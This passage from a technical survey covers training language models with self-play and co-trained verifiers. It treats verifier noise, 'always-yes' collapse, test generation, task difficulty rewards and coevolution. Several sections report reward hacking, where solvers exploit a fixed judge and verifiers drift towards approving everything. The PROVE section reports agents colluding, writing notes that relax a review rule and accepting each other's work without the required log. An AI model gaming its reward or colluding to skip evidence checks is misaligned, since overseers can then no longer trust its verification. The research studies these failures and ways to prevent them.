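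where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every factor is positive. So if J is above zero, wrong attempts die out, however slowly. If J is below zero, they take over. A J of 0.5 should roughly double the number of steps needed.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems with randomly corrupted verdicts, using five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

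| J | Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction near zero is striking. The runs were too short to confirm the theory's other prediction, that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

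Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 374 short programming problems and, with probability p, inverted every verdict in a group of attempts. Up to 20% noise, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result, though the confidence interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and from 40% performance dropped substantially. Training tolerates this noise because inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage A, so the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, which has the same sign as A as long as p is below one half. Noise that hit single attempts or single tests seemed to do more harm at the same rate, although few runs support that comparison.

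Researchers disagree about how harmful noise is. Plesner and colleagues themselves cite *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) as a rebuttal to findings that models can learn from incorrect rewards.

The inverted groups help explain why self-play is more fragile. When the solver's samples share a wrong answer, an agreement reward also reverses every advantage, and the reversal is exact when there are only two answers. But Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time the model met a problem, so a problem that pushed the solver the wrong way once usually pushed it the right way the next time. Under an agreement reward, the same tasks push the solver the wrong way every time, making the wrong answer more common with each update.

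Lasting errors are not enough to cause collapse, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites that naturally let some faulty programs through, and those programs' share of the reward did not grow in any of the three families of runs. On average, the suites still passed correct programs more often than faulty ones, which keeps J above zero. Close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, so the average hid considerable damage on particular tasks. Plesner and colleagues saw a worse outcome when they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The solver's true score peaked at 0.704, against 0.900 with real tests, and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. That was a single run with a fixed judge, and judges that train along with the solver bring further problems.

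Pu and colleagues interpret the contrast differently, treating the gate as a classifier of tasks, so that J = 1 − ε, where ε is the leak rate. Their loop collapsed at a leak rate of 40% (J = 0.6), so they conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero. They attribute the collapse to feedback in which bad tasks enter the pool and shift the proposer towards producing more of them.

But their J describes how well the gate sorts *tasks*, whereas J in Rad and colleagues' theory describes how well the verifier sorts *attempts*. In the example with 12 shared wrong answers, a majority vote accepts every wrong attempt and rejects every correct one, so the verifier's J is −1 even if the gate is perfect. The theory then predicts the collapse that occurs. Rad and colleagues allow for J to change during training, but they kept it fixed in their experiments.

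The feedback loop may well exist too, but Pu and colleagues didn't isolate it, which would take a run with the same contaminated tasks and a proposer that no longer learns. The fall in accuracy to below 0.01 in the ungated Python runs with grounded solvers also remains unexplained. If ambiguous tasks merely made the reward uninformative, J would be near zero and accuracy should have stayed near 0.14, as it roughly did in Rad and colleagues' experiment.

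### Does gating matter more than reward design?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability under any reward, and that no reward is sufficient without a gate. In a loop that writes Python programs and predicts their output, the gate is indeed the first thing to get right, because the difference between roughly 0.7 and less than 0.01 is too large, and too consistent across four ungated runs, to be due to chance. The evidence beyond that setting is limited, since it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and two output-prediction tasks.

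The range of rewards was also narrow, and every proposer could earn the full reward for tasks that nobody solved. Absolute Zero's exception for such tasks would remove the incentive to write programs with random output, but not the incentive to write the three-word program, which a solver still gets right occasionally. It is unknown whether such a rule could sustain an ungated loop, but the claim that "no reward is sufficient" covers only the four combinations that Pu and colleagues tried.

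It is also hard to separate the gate from the reward in Python. Running a program twice filters tasks, but it also checks that the answer key is reproducible. When the gate is off, a "grounded" solver earns its reward by matching an output that may never occur again. One could also describe the experiment as showing that a grounded reward works if its source gives reproducible answers.

The more doubtful half of the claim is that the gate is sufficient. A validity check can't remove a well-formed task on which most attempts make the same mistake, and the agreement reward will reinforce that mistake. The gated intrinsic runs presumably did well because the correct answer was usually more common than any single wrong one. Pu and colleagues cite supporting work by He and colleagues, which found that intrinsic rewards succeed when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and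 fail when it doesn't. R-Zero's increasingly unreliable majority votes suggest that this condition may not hold on harder material.

R-Zero also shows how much the result depends on an interpreter. Without one, its gate relies on the solver's own votes and therefore shares the solver's mistakes. Pu and colleagues' gate did not rely on the solver's votes, but it checked only that a task was valid, so it would have passed valid but useless programs.

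## Training the verifier together with the solver

A gate can keep malformed tasks out of training, but a verifier still has to check whether attempts at the remaining tasks are correct. Running code can't show whether a short story is good, so the verifier for work like that has to be a model. Developers can leave that model fixed or train it along with the solver.

### Why a fixed verifier may not be enough

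A solver can learn to exploit a fixed judge's mistakes, as in Plesner and colleagues' run, where the judge's scores kept rising while the true score fell. The solver can also improve beyond the judge's ability to grade it. *J-Zero* compared a judge trained in every round with a fixed one, using a 4-billion-parameter solver. Both solvers improved at about the same pace for three rounds, then the one with the fixed judge levelled off. It ended 1.7 points lower than the other on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. This is probably because the fixed judge could no longer distinguish the solver's better answers from its worse ones, which is loss of gradient on the verifier's side.

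Even so, starting with a good judge contributed more than training it later. The fixed judge produced 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. It was a reward model that other researchers had already trained to score answers by preference.

A verifier can also become outdated because the solver's mistakes change. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write code and to judge pairs of programs. One version judged programs it had just written, while the other judged programs the base model had written before training began. Both versions had the same correct labels to learn from, but the one that judged its own recent programs did better on all three coding benchmarks.

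### How saying yes to everything can pay

If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a verifier gets a reward of 1 for each right verdict, a verifier that accepts every answer gets 80. One that accepts 75% of the correct answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones gets only 75, even though its verdicts help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts, 80 correct and 20 wrong | Right verdicts, equal numbers |
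|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Always no | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Useful | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

Suppose 80% of the solver's answers are correct and the verifier cannot yet tell good answers from bad. If it says yes with probability y, its accuracy is 0.8y + 0.2(1 − y) = 0.2 + 0.6y, so every increase in y raises its accuracy until it always says yes. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, its accuracy is 0.5 for any y, and it can improve only by learning to tell the answers apart.

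Balanced sampling also ties the verifier's reward to the solver's improvement. The solver can improve only if Rad and colleagues' J, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, is above zero. On a balanced sample, the verifier's accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so rewarding accuracy rewards a higher J. A verifier that accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a J of zero, even if its accuracy is high on an unbalanced sample.

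When most answers are wrong, as on hard tasks early in training, the verifier can score well by rejecting every answer, just as it can by accepting every answer when most are correct. The mix shifts as the solver improves, so developers have to keep rebalancing the training data. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, they can discard 60 of the correct ones or count each wrong one four times. Both methods require knowing which answers are correct, and a loop without an answer key doesn't have that information.

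### One model that writes and judges

The incentives are worse if the same weights serve as both solver and verifier and the verifier's verdicts are also the solver's reward. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL* with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The tasks were prompts with explicit requirements, such as a fixed number of bullet points or a forbidden word. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, and the solver's reward rose with each question the verifier answered yes. Dash and colleagues measured real progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that simple rules can check.

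| Verifier during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model itself, changing with the solver | 400 | 55.1 |
| The starting model, fixed | 200 | 73.8 |
| A separate 20-billion-parameter model, fixed | 500 | 84.2 |
| A separate 120-billion-parameter model, fixed | 500 | 85.0 |
| The rules themselves | 500 | 88.9 |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |

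Dash and colleagues call the 19-point drop "always-yes collapse" and give two causes. First, the verifier shares the solver's blind spots, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the answers the solver tends to write. Second, an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the verifier more lenient, and nothing in the training objective favours improving the answers.

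When the fixed starting model served as the verifier, it had the same blind spots, but training against it neither helped nor harmed the solver. The damage therefore seems to come from letting the verifier change, though the two runs also differed in length. The evidence that the verifier collapsed is indirect. The true score fell while the measured reward rose, as would happen if the verifier approved nearly everything.

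Dash and colleagues' safeguards all apply to the verifier. They collected several verdicts on each checklist question instead of one. They also trained the verifier role on examples with known labels and on recent solver answers where the verdicts largely agreed, and they penalised yes votes on answers that had failed at least one item. With eight verdicts per question, the score reached 77.0, about 3 points above the start. With the separate 20-billion-parameter verifier, the score rose 10 points, though over a longer run. The run with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, so it doesn't show that the safeguards would prevent collapse over 400 steps, the length of the run that collapsed.

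The penalty can also be too heavy. Dash and colleagues got 75.6 with a light penalty and 74.8 with a heavier one, and they suspect that a heavy penalty suppresses deserved yes votes. With 541 prompts the difference could be chance, but too much pressure against yes would eventually make the verifier reject answers that deserve a yes.

### A verifier that rejects everything

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, observed that opposite failure directly. They worked on mathematics without an answer key and started, like R-Zero, from a majority vote among the solver's answers. To catch wrong majorities, they had the same model check its own solutions:

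1. The solver writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional key.
2. The model, now acting as verifier, checks up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. Unless most of them pass, the question drops out of training.
3. The verifier earns a reward for accepting these majority solutions and for rejecting a solution with the *least* common answer. It judges both kinds equally often.
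4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model writes a revised one.

The comparison method combined the majority vote with an older recipe for verifying and revising, which did not balance the two kinds. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted fell to almost zero, while the share of wrong answers that it rejected rose to nearly 100%. The model revises every answer it rejects, so it discarded its correct answers too. Final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero, and accuracy on the first attempt collapsed soon afterwards.

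Pan and colleagues explain that solutions reaching the majority answer tend to look alike, whereas wrong solutions vary widely. The verifier therefore trains on many kinds of wrong solutions and few kinds of right ones, and ends up rejecting everything. An excess of wrong answers probably can't explain the collapse alone. The Llama model solved 43% of a standard set of competition problems before training, and the majority answer is always at least as common as the correct one. If the training problems were similar, rejecting every solution would have been right at most 57% of the time, which is a weak incentive to do so. The run that collapsed also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO instead of GRPO), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

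There is a separate theoretical argument for balance. Pan and colleagues show that when GRPO compares several verdicts on the same answer, the strength of the update is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of a yes. Correct answers push the verifier towards yes and wrong answers push it towards no. Say the verifier accepts correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time. The strengths are 0.3 and 0.5, so a balanced sample mostly trains the verifier to reject wrong answers, which is its weakness. With four correct answers for every wrong one, the totals are 1.2 and 0.5, and the verifier drifts towards yes instead. Both strengths approach zero as p approaches 1, however. Balancing can keep a verifier from collapsing, but it offers little help to one that already says yes to everything.

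In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the balanced version worked fairly well. At first the verifier filtered out about 22% of the wrong answers, and by the end nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of the correct ones. That raises J from roughly 0.17 to 0.45. The provisional key, which was right for about 75% of questions at the start, became right for 88%. Pan and colleagues then removed parts of the method and measured first-attempt accuracy, which comes to these averages over four benchmarks:

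| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 33.1% |
| Verifier filters questions but doesn't train | 33.4% |
| Verifier trains but doesn't filter questions | 34.6% |
| Full method | 36.9% |

An untrained verifier was almost useless as a filter. Learning to verify seems to have helped the solver slightly even when the verdicts removed no questions, perhaps because one model plays both roles. The verifier also needed extended reasoning. When Pan and colleagues removed it, the verifier's responses shrank from over 500 tokens (word fragments) to almost none within 100 steps, and its accuracy stayed lower.

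All the verifier's labels still come from the majority vote. When the majority is wrong, training teaches the verifier to accept the error and perhaps to reject the only correct solution. This did limited damage because most majorities were right. The method has fewer reliable labels to learn from on harder material, where R-Zero's majority votes became less reliable.

### Comparing two answers instead of grading one

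A verifier can be biased towards accepting solutions even without this kind of training. Singh and colleagues describe a programming problem on which 4 of 16 candidate programs were correct. When the model graded each program separately from 1 to 10, it gave 12 of them a 10 and then picked a program that was too slow. When it compared programs in pairs, it picked a correct one. Pairwise comparison makes the verifier distinguish between programs, so a general tendency towards high marks matters less.

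V1's training therefore shows the verifier two programs at once. It gives each a score v between 0 and 1, and the dataset's own tests determine the true value y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. For each program the verifier earns

1 − |v − y|, if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and nothing otherwise,

and its reward is the average over the two. Singh and colleagues added the cut-off because without it the verifier learned to give every program about 0.5. The formula doesn't quite explain this. If a program has a 70% chance of being correct, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average and a score of 0.5 earns only 0.5, so committing pays better even without the cut-off. But a verifier that has no idea yet earns 0.5 either way and has no reason to leave the middle. With the cut-off, a middling score earns nothing.

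The second collapse involved both the solver and the verifier. When the verifier trained on pairs of wrong programs, the solver could drift into writing empty programs, which are very easy to recognise as wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program. This prevents that drift but brings back some of the imbalance. If half of the pairs contain two correct programs and half contain one, 75% of the programs are correct, so a verifier that labels every program correct is right 75% of the time.

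Learning to judge programs also made V1 better at writing them. Of the eight samples allowed per problem, a model trained only to write code used all eight to write programs, while V1 used four to write programs and four to judge them. V1 still solved more problems on the first attempt, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on the three benchmarks.

*J-Zero* also trains its judge on pairs, but has no tests to label them. For each pair, the judge's loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

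−log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. A judge that raises every score by the same amount gains nothing, so the incentive to approve everything disappears.

The labels come from how each answer was produced. In the first kind of pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver is trained to answer tasks. In the second, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger assembles the result, which counts as better than an answer the solver wrote in one pass. Neither label depends on the judge's output, so training the judge on these labels can't simply reinforce its existing biases.

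*J-Zero* checked the labels by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, compare the answers in every pair, leaving out ties. The solver's answers beat the challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. The assembled answers won only 21.1% of their comparisons at first and fewer than half until the fourth round, but later won 70% to 80%. If both kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the labels in the first round were right, barely better than chance. This may partly explain why training the judge made no visible difference during the first three rounds.

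The judge may also learn to recognise the solver's style instead of good answers. It would then give the solver high scores for that style, which is a subtler version of approving every answer. The gains on outside benchmarks suggest that this wasn't the main effect, and the judge also improved on a separate benchmark for reward models.

### Tests that a model writes

For programming tasks, the verifier can write tests instead of verdicts. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), each test pairs an input with its expected output, and a program that passes every test counts as correct.

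The interpreter checks only whether the program and the test agree. For example, the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, but a model that wrongly treats the median as always being one of the listed numbers may write a program that returns 3 and a test that expects 3. That program would pass the test, and a correct program would fail it. Majority voting has the same problem when most of the answers share a mistake.

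Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much such shared errors matter. Let u be the share of generated tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes the correct tests and fails the wrong ones, so its advantage over a wrong program is

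μ = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b.

μ is J with a test as the verifier. Suppose that 60% of the tests are correct and a wrong program passes 30% of the correct tests. If wrong programs rarely make the same mistake as wrong tests, say b = 0.05, μ is 0.40. If they always make the same mistake (b = 1), μ drops to 0.02. If, in addition, only half of the tests are correct, μ is −0.15, which means that wrong programs pass more tests on average than correct programs do.

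Wang and colleagues prove that when μ is above zero, a correct program will almost always rank above a wrong one given enough tests. Their bound depends on μ² times the number of tests, so the same guarantee takes 400 times as many tests at a μ of 0.02 as at 0.40. The proof also assumes that the tests are independent, which is false if a model misreads the problem in the same way every time, because additional tests then repeat the error.

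Wang and colleagues' system, CURE, has one model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A test that every correct program passes earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. A test that any correct program fails loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. A test that every program passes earns zero, as does a test that every program fails, so the model gains no reward by collapsing to either kind. The researchers warn that rewarding a test just because all correct programs pass it would encourage trivial tests.

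CURE uses tests that come with the dataset to determine which programs are correct, and the solver's reward depends only on those tests. A bad generated test therefore can't cause a wrong program to be rewarded during training. The generated tests are mainly used afterwards to choose among candidate programs. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE improved accuracy by 5.3% for single programs and by 9.0% for programs chosen using generated tests.

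Generated tests can also become too easy. Huang, Yu and Wei (2026) found in *ACE* that a moderately good solver soon passes most of them. In their method, a model writes test inputs without expected outputs, and a program fails if it crashes or runs too long. The method prefers inputs that make some candidate programs fail but not others, an early example of choosing tests by how well they distinguish between programs.

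Tests without expected outputs can't have wrong ones, but a program that always returns 0 would pass them all. ACE excludes such programs by also requiring programs to pass enough of the dataset's tests. After five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 32.4% to 37.5%, compared with 33.2% for a model trained with CURE. Among 7-billion-parameter models, however, CURE's scored slightly higher on the benchmark MBPP, at 29.5% against 28.8%.

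Two other precautions help keep the tests' expected outputs correct. According to *Code-A1* (2026), developers commonly use a stronger model's solution to filter out bad tests. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) have the proposer write a reference program first and derive the final problem statement from it. Running the program produces the expected outputs. If the statement describes the program accurately, a bug in the program makes the problem strange but leaves the expected outputs correct. Yoshiyama and colleagues warn that the proposer can still drift towards problems that exploit its reward.

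### Agents that approve each other's work

A verifier can drift towards accepting everything even when its weights don't change. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task and then accept or reject the other's result. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. But a log runs to several thousand characters and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject every time.

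The feedback penalizes agents for following the rule. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and about 87% of the work is correct. A correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting everything earns 8.7 on average and rejecting everything earns 1.3. The incentive is the same as in the example with 80% correct answers, but here the agents learn from notes in their memory. Typically an agent follows the rule, learns that its verdict was wrong, writes itself a note that relaxes the rule, and accepts the next time.

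With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted work without the log in 65% of episodes, which Luo and colleagues call collusion. Most of the work was correct, but the agents had stopped requiring the evidence that would reveal errors. Greater capability did not prevent collusion. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most but colluded in 82% of episodes, while the open model Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14%.

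An obvious remedy is a larger penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues show that if a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting bad work costs an extra λ, blind acceptance still pays unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of work that is correct. At p = 0.87 that is about 11, and it grows without limit as the agents become more reliable.

They based the training reward on evidence instead:

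| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

A program searches the messages for the log's text to check whether the log arrived. If it didn't, rejecting is now better for any p. Training used 192 interactions of six episodes each, and the agents still saw the old, misleading feedback throughout. On ten new task sequences, collusion fell from 65% to 1% of episodes, with no detectable change in how many tasks the agents solved. The agents still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule, but they followed only 9% of these notes with an unsupported acceptance, down from 72%. A trained agent also resisted collusion with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

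Rejecting was always right in that test, so a verifier that rejects everything would have scored perfectly. Luo and colleagues ruled this out with a second setting in which the agents could send the log. Once the log arrived, trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time, almost the same as before training.

PROVE taught the agents to insist on evidence much more than it taught them to use it. The reported rates imply that, where the agents could send logs, trained agents still accepted a little over half of the faulty work, compared with about 70% before training. The program checks only that the log arrived, not whether the agent examined it carefully.

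Training the agents only as reviewers also made them worse at their own tasks. After four updates, a version that gave no reward for those tasks solved 80.8% of them, down from 85.8% before training. A version trained with that reward solved 86.7%. As in Soft-SVeRL, the two roles share weights, so training one can damage the other.

### What each remedy keeps out of the models' reach

All of these remedies hold something fixed while the verifier changes, but they differ in how much.

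| Work | What the models cannot change | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Labelled examples for the verifier | Leniency towards answers unlike those examples |
| Pan and colleagues | Equal numbers of majority and minority answers | A wrong majority supplies wrong labels |
| Singh and colleagues | The dataset's tests | Most of the programs judged may be correct, which favours yes |
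| *J-Zero* | The rules for ranking answers | A rule may be false |
| *Learning to Solve and Verify* | The interpreter | Program and test share an error |
| Wang and colleagues | The dataset's tests | Errors that those tests miss |
| Huang and colleagues, with ACE | Crashes, time-outs and the dataset's tests | Wrong outputs that those tests miss |
| Luo and colleagues | The check for the log, and the true quality of the work | An agent receives the log but overlooks the fault |

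The dataset's tests offer the strongest protection in this list, but V1 and CURE also faced an easier problem. In both, those tests decide the solver's reward, and the trained verifier mainly helps to choose among answers later. If that verifier collapsed, it could harm the solver only through the shared weights. In Soft-SVeRL, CoVerRL and J-Zero, the verifier's verdicts shape the solver's training, so a collapse would directly harm the solver. Good results from V1 and CURE are therefore little evidence about how safe it is to train a solver on the verdicts of a changing verifier.

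A formal verifier would give even firmer protection, because training cannot make it more lenient. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a program must come with enough proof for a proof checker to confirm that it meets its specification. A model can still write pointless specifications, however, so the difficulty is again in screening the proposed tasks.

CoVerRL and J-Zero train without correct labels by relying on assumptions that usually hold, such as that the majority answer is right or that an assembled answer is better. Developers can check such an assumption on a small sample before training. In J-Zero's first round, about four out of five labels that favoured assembled answers were backwards, and detecting this required a judge from outside the training loop.

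## Setting difficulty so that tasks keep teaching

A solver may learn nothing from a task even when the task is valid and its verifier is reliable. In the numbers game, selection stopped once one population won every contest. Similarly, GRPO gets no learning signal from a task when all the attempts at it get the same score. How often this happens depends on the solve rate, so the reward that steers the proposer towards harder or easier tasks also determines how much computation is wasted.

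### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

Suppose the solver makes n independent attempts at a task, and each succeeds with probability s. All n succeed with probability sⁿ, and all n fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance that every attempt gets the same score is therefore

sⁿ + (1 − s)ⁿ.

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, prove the same formula and call the event reward collapse.

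| Solve rate s | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.875 | 34% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with a solve rate of 0.01 wastes as many groups as one with 0.99. At either rate, about 12 of every 13 groups of eight attempts teach the solver nothing, and it makes roughly 100 attempts for each group it learns from. Larger groups help, but they take more compute. Liu and colleagues calculate that a task with a 1% solve rate needs a group of 299 attempts to bring the chance of a wasted group below 5%. This number rises in inverse proportion as the solve rate falls.

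Groups that contain both successes and failures still produce large advantages when the split is uneven. If ŝ is the share of successes in a group, the average size of the advantages is 2√(ŝ(1 − ŝ)), which is 1 for an even split and 0.66 when seven of eight attempts succeed. So an easy task loses its value mainly because most of its groups contain no failures.

A batch can have a healthy average solve rate even when no group of attempts at the same task has mixed results. If half the tasks have a solve rate of 1 and the other half have a solve rate of 0, the average is 50%. Anyone monitoring the training loop therefore needs the solve rates of individual tasks, or the share of groups with mixed results.

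### Three rewards for difficulty

The proposer's reward should steer tasks away from solve rates (s) of 0 and 1. Absolute Zero uses 1 − s but gives no reward when s = 0, and R-Zero uses 2 min(s, 1 − s). A smooth alternative is 4s(1 − s), which is four times the variance of a single pass-or-fail result.

| | s = 0.125 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| min(s, 1 − s) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
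| 4s(1 − s) | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Chance that eight attempts all score the same | 34% | 0.8% | 34% |

On paper, 1 − s pays most for tasks at the edge of impossibility. In practice the exception for unsolved tasks moves the target, because the proposer's reward depends on a handful of attempts and a very hard task often has no successes among them. With n attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ.

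For n = 8 attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.65, at a solve rate s of about 0.26. It falls to 0.53 at s = 0.125 and 0.50 at s = 0.5, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 16 attempts, the peak moves down to a solve rate of about 0.17. A developer who increases the number of attempts to estimate s better therefore also rewards the proposer for writing harder tasks, probably without meaning to.

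The other two rewards both peak at s = ½ and rank tasks in the same order, but they score near misses differently. Eight attempts give a rough estimate of s, with a standard error of about 0.18 when s is ½, so a task of ideal difficulty will often show three successes instead of four. The doubled version of min(s, 1 − s) then gives a reward of 0.75, and the parabola gives 0.94. The parabola penalizes bad luck less near the middle and falls more steeply towards the edges, where groups start to go to waste.

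There is a case for aiming at a solve rate somewhat below ½, as Absolute Zero does. Tasks with solve rates of 0.125 and 0.875 waste equally many groups today, but as the solver improves, the hard task passes through the useful middle range while the easy one moves towards 1. However, a low solve rate can also mean that the task is broken. Pu and colleagues' ungated proposer earned high rewards for programs whose output nobody could predict, and a reward that peaks at ½ would have been much lower for the worst of them. The safe distance below ½ therefore depends on how much one trusts the gate to reject broken tasks.

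### Rewarding moderate victories

Evolutionary computation has a close relative of the parabola. Cartlidge and Seth Bullock introduced "reduced virulence" in 2002 to stop one population from leaving the other behind, and Cartlidge develops it at length in his thesis. The idea comes from disease. The myxoma virus, which people released in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of the animals it infected. Milder strains then spread, since a virus that kills its host quickly has little time to reach another. In the same spirit, a parasite in the algorithm earns its highest fitness by winning many of its contests but not all of them:

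fitness = 2x/v − x²/v² = 1 − (1 − x/v)²,

where x is the parasite's score and v, between 0.5 and 1, is the virulence (the thesis writes λ). The maximum is at x = v. At v = 1 more wins are always better, as in ordinary coevolution. At v = 0.75 a parasite that wins everything does no better than one with a score of 0.5. At v = 0.5 the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), and if x is the share of attempts that fail, this is exactly 4s(1 − s).

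In Cartlidge's thesis, x is a parasite's score divided by the best score in its generation, so the best parasite always has x = 1. Two later papers by Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge omit this division from the description and treat x as the plain share of wins. The two definitions match if some parasite wins every contest, as usually happens when one side is about to break away, but they differ when the parasites are weak. Suppose the hardest task in a batch defeats the solver only 40% of the time. Under the thesis's definition with v = 0.5, that task gets no reward and the top reward goes to tasks that defeat the solver 20% of the time, so a batch that was already too easy would get easier. Under the plain version, 4s(1 − s), the hardest task gets a reward of 0.96. A language-model proposer should presumably use the plain version.

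Dividing by the best parasite's win rate matters in the other direction too. Cartlidge reports that in a version of the coin-tossing game, v = 0.5 broke up the collusion between the heads camp and the tails camp, which merged into generalists that could handle either result. He explains that the parasites had an incentive to move to half of the best parasite's win rate, which drew them away from the 50% they scored while the camps lasted. If their scores had been based on the plain share of wins, 50% would already have been their optimum, and they would have had no incentive to move.

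#### What it did in experiments

In the numbers game, Cartlidge repeated his runs with mutations favouring the parasites, but set v = 0.75 from the start. The two populations stayed in contact throughout, even with the stronger of the two advantages. Lowering v after contact had broken did not restore it any sooner. In 30 runs that began with the populations far apart, they took just as long to meet at every value of v, because a reward formula has no effect when there are no differences in score. Once they met, a lower v helped to keep them together.

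He also compared reduced virulence with an older remedy, Rosin's "phantom parasite", which slightly lowers the score of any parasite that beats every opponent. Absolute Zero's exception for unsolved tasks is a similar but harsher rule, because it removes the whole reward. The phantom parasite did better than no remedy but worse than v = 0.75 when one side had a large advantage. This makes sense because a parasite can still win all contests but one without a penalty.

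As a harder test, Cartlidge evolved sorting networks of 45 comparisons to sort 13 numbers, with 30 runs for each condition. In small populations, v = 0.75 and v = 0.5 both produced significantly better networks than full virulence did. When parasites could meet hosts from anywhere on the grid, this advantage shrank as the populations grew from 25 to 225, which fits the explanation, since large populations rarely lose contact. In those runs, fully virulent parasites did no better than *random* test lists until the populations reached 100. Opponents that adapt can also be worse than ones that don't. In the numbers game, hosts that faced random opponents had about 60 ones out of 100, whereas hosts that had lost contact with evolving opponents drifted at about 50.

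Moderation has a price. When Cartlidge made contact certain by letting a single population compete against itself, its average after 600 generations depended heavily on v:

| Virulence | Average number of ones, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| v = 1 | 99.1 |
| v = 0.75 | 94.8 |
| v = 0.5 | 75.1 |

A reward of 4s(1 − s) would probably do much less harm in a language-model loop than this result suggests. He measured the quality of the same population that received the moderated reward, so the algorithm was selecting mediocre members by design. In a language-model loop, the proposer's reward can peak at s = ½ while the solver still earns full reward for every success.

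Adjusting v during the run is one way to avoid choosing it. Cartlidge measured how many of the possible scores occurred in a population, lowered v when scores bunched together, and raised it when they spread out. In the numbers game, this method maintained contact well and reached 99.2 out of 100 when the population competed against itself. For sorting networks, it did no better than a fixed v of 0.75 or 0.5.

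### Slowing the leader and helping the straggler

"Substitution of the fittest", which Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed in 2021, leaves the reward formula alone and has no setting to tune. It watches the gap δ between the two populations' average scores. Whenever the gap has grown since the last generation, the algorithm does three things:

1. It calculates a number of substitutions, n · δ^(1/δ), rounded up, where n is the population size. With 25 candidates, a gap of 0.3 gives one substitution and a gap of 0.5 gives seven.
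2. In the leading population, copies of the lowest scorers replace that many of the highest scorers. In the trailing population, copies of the highest scorers replace the lowest.
3. It subtracts δ from every score in the leading population and adds δ to every score in the trailing one, within the limits of 0 and 1. Many scores end up tied at a limit, which makes selection in both populations more random.

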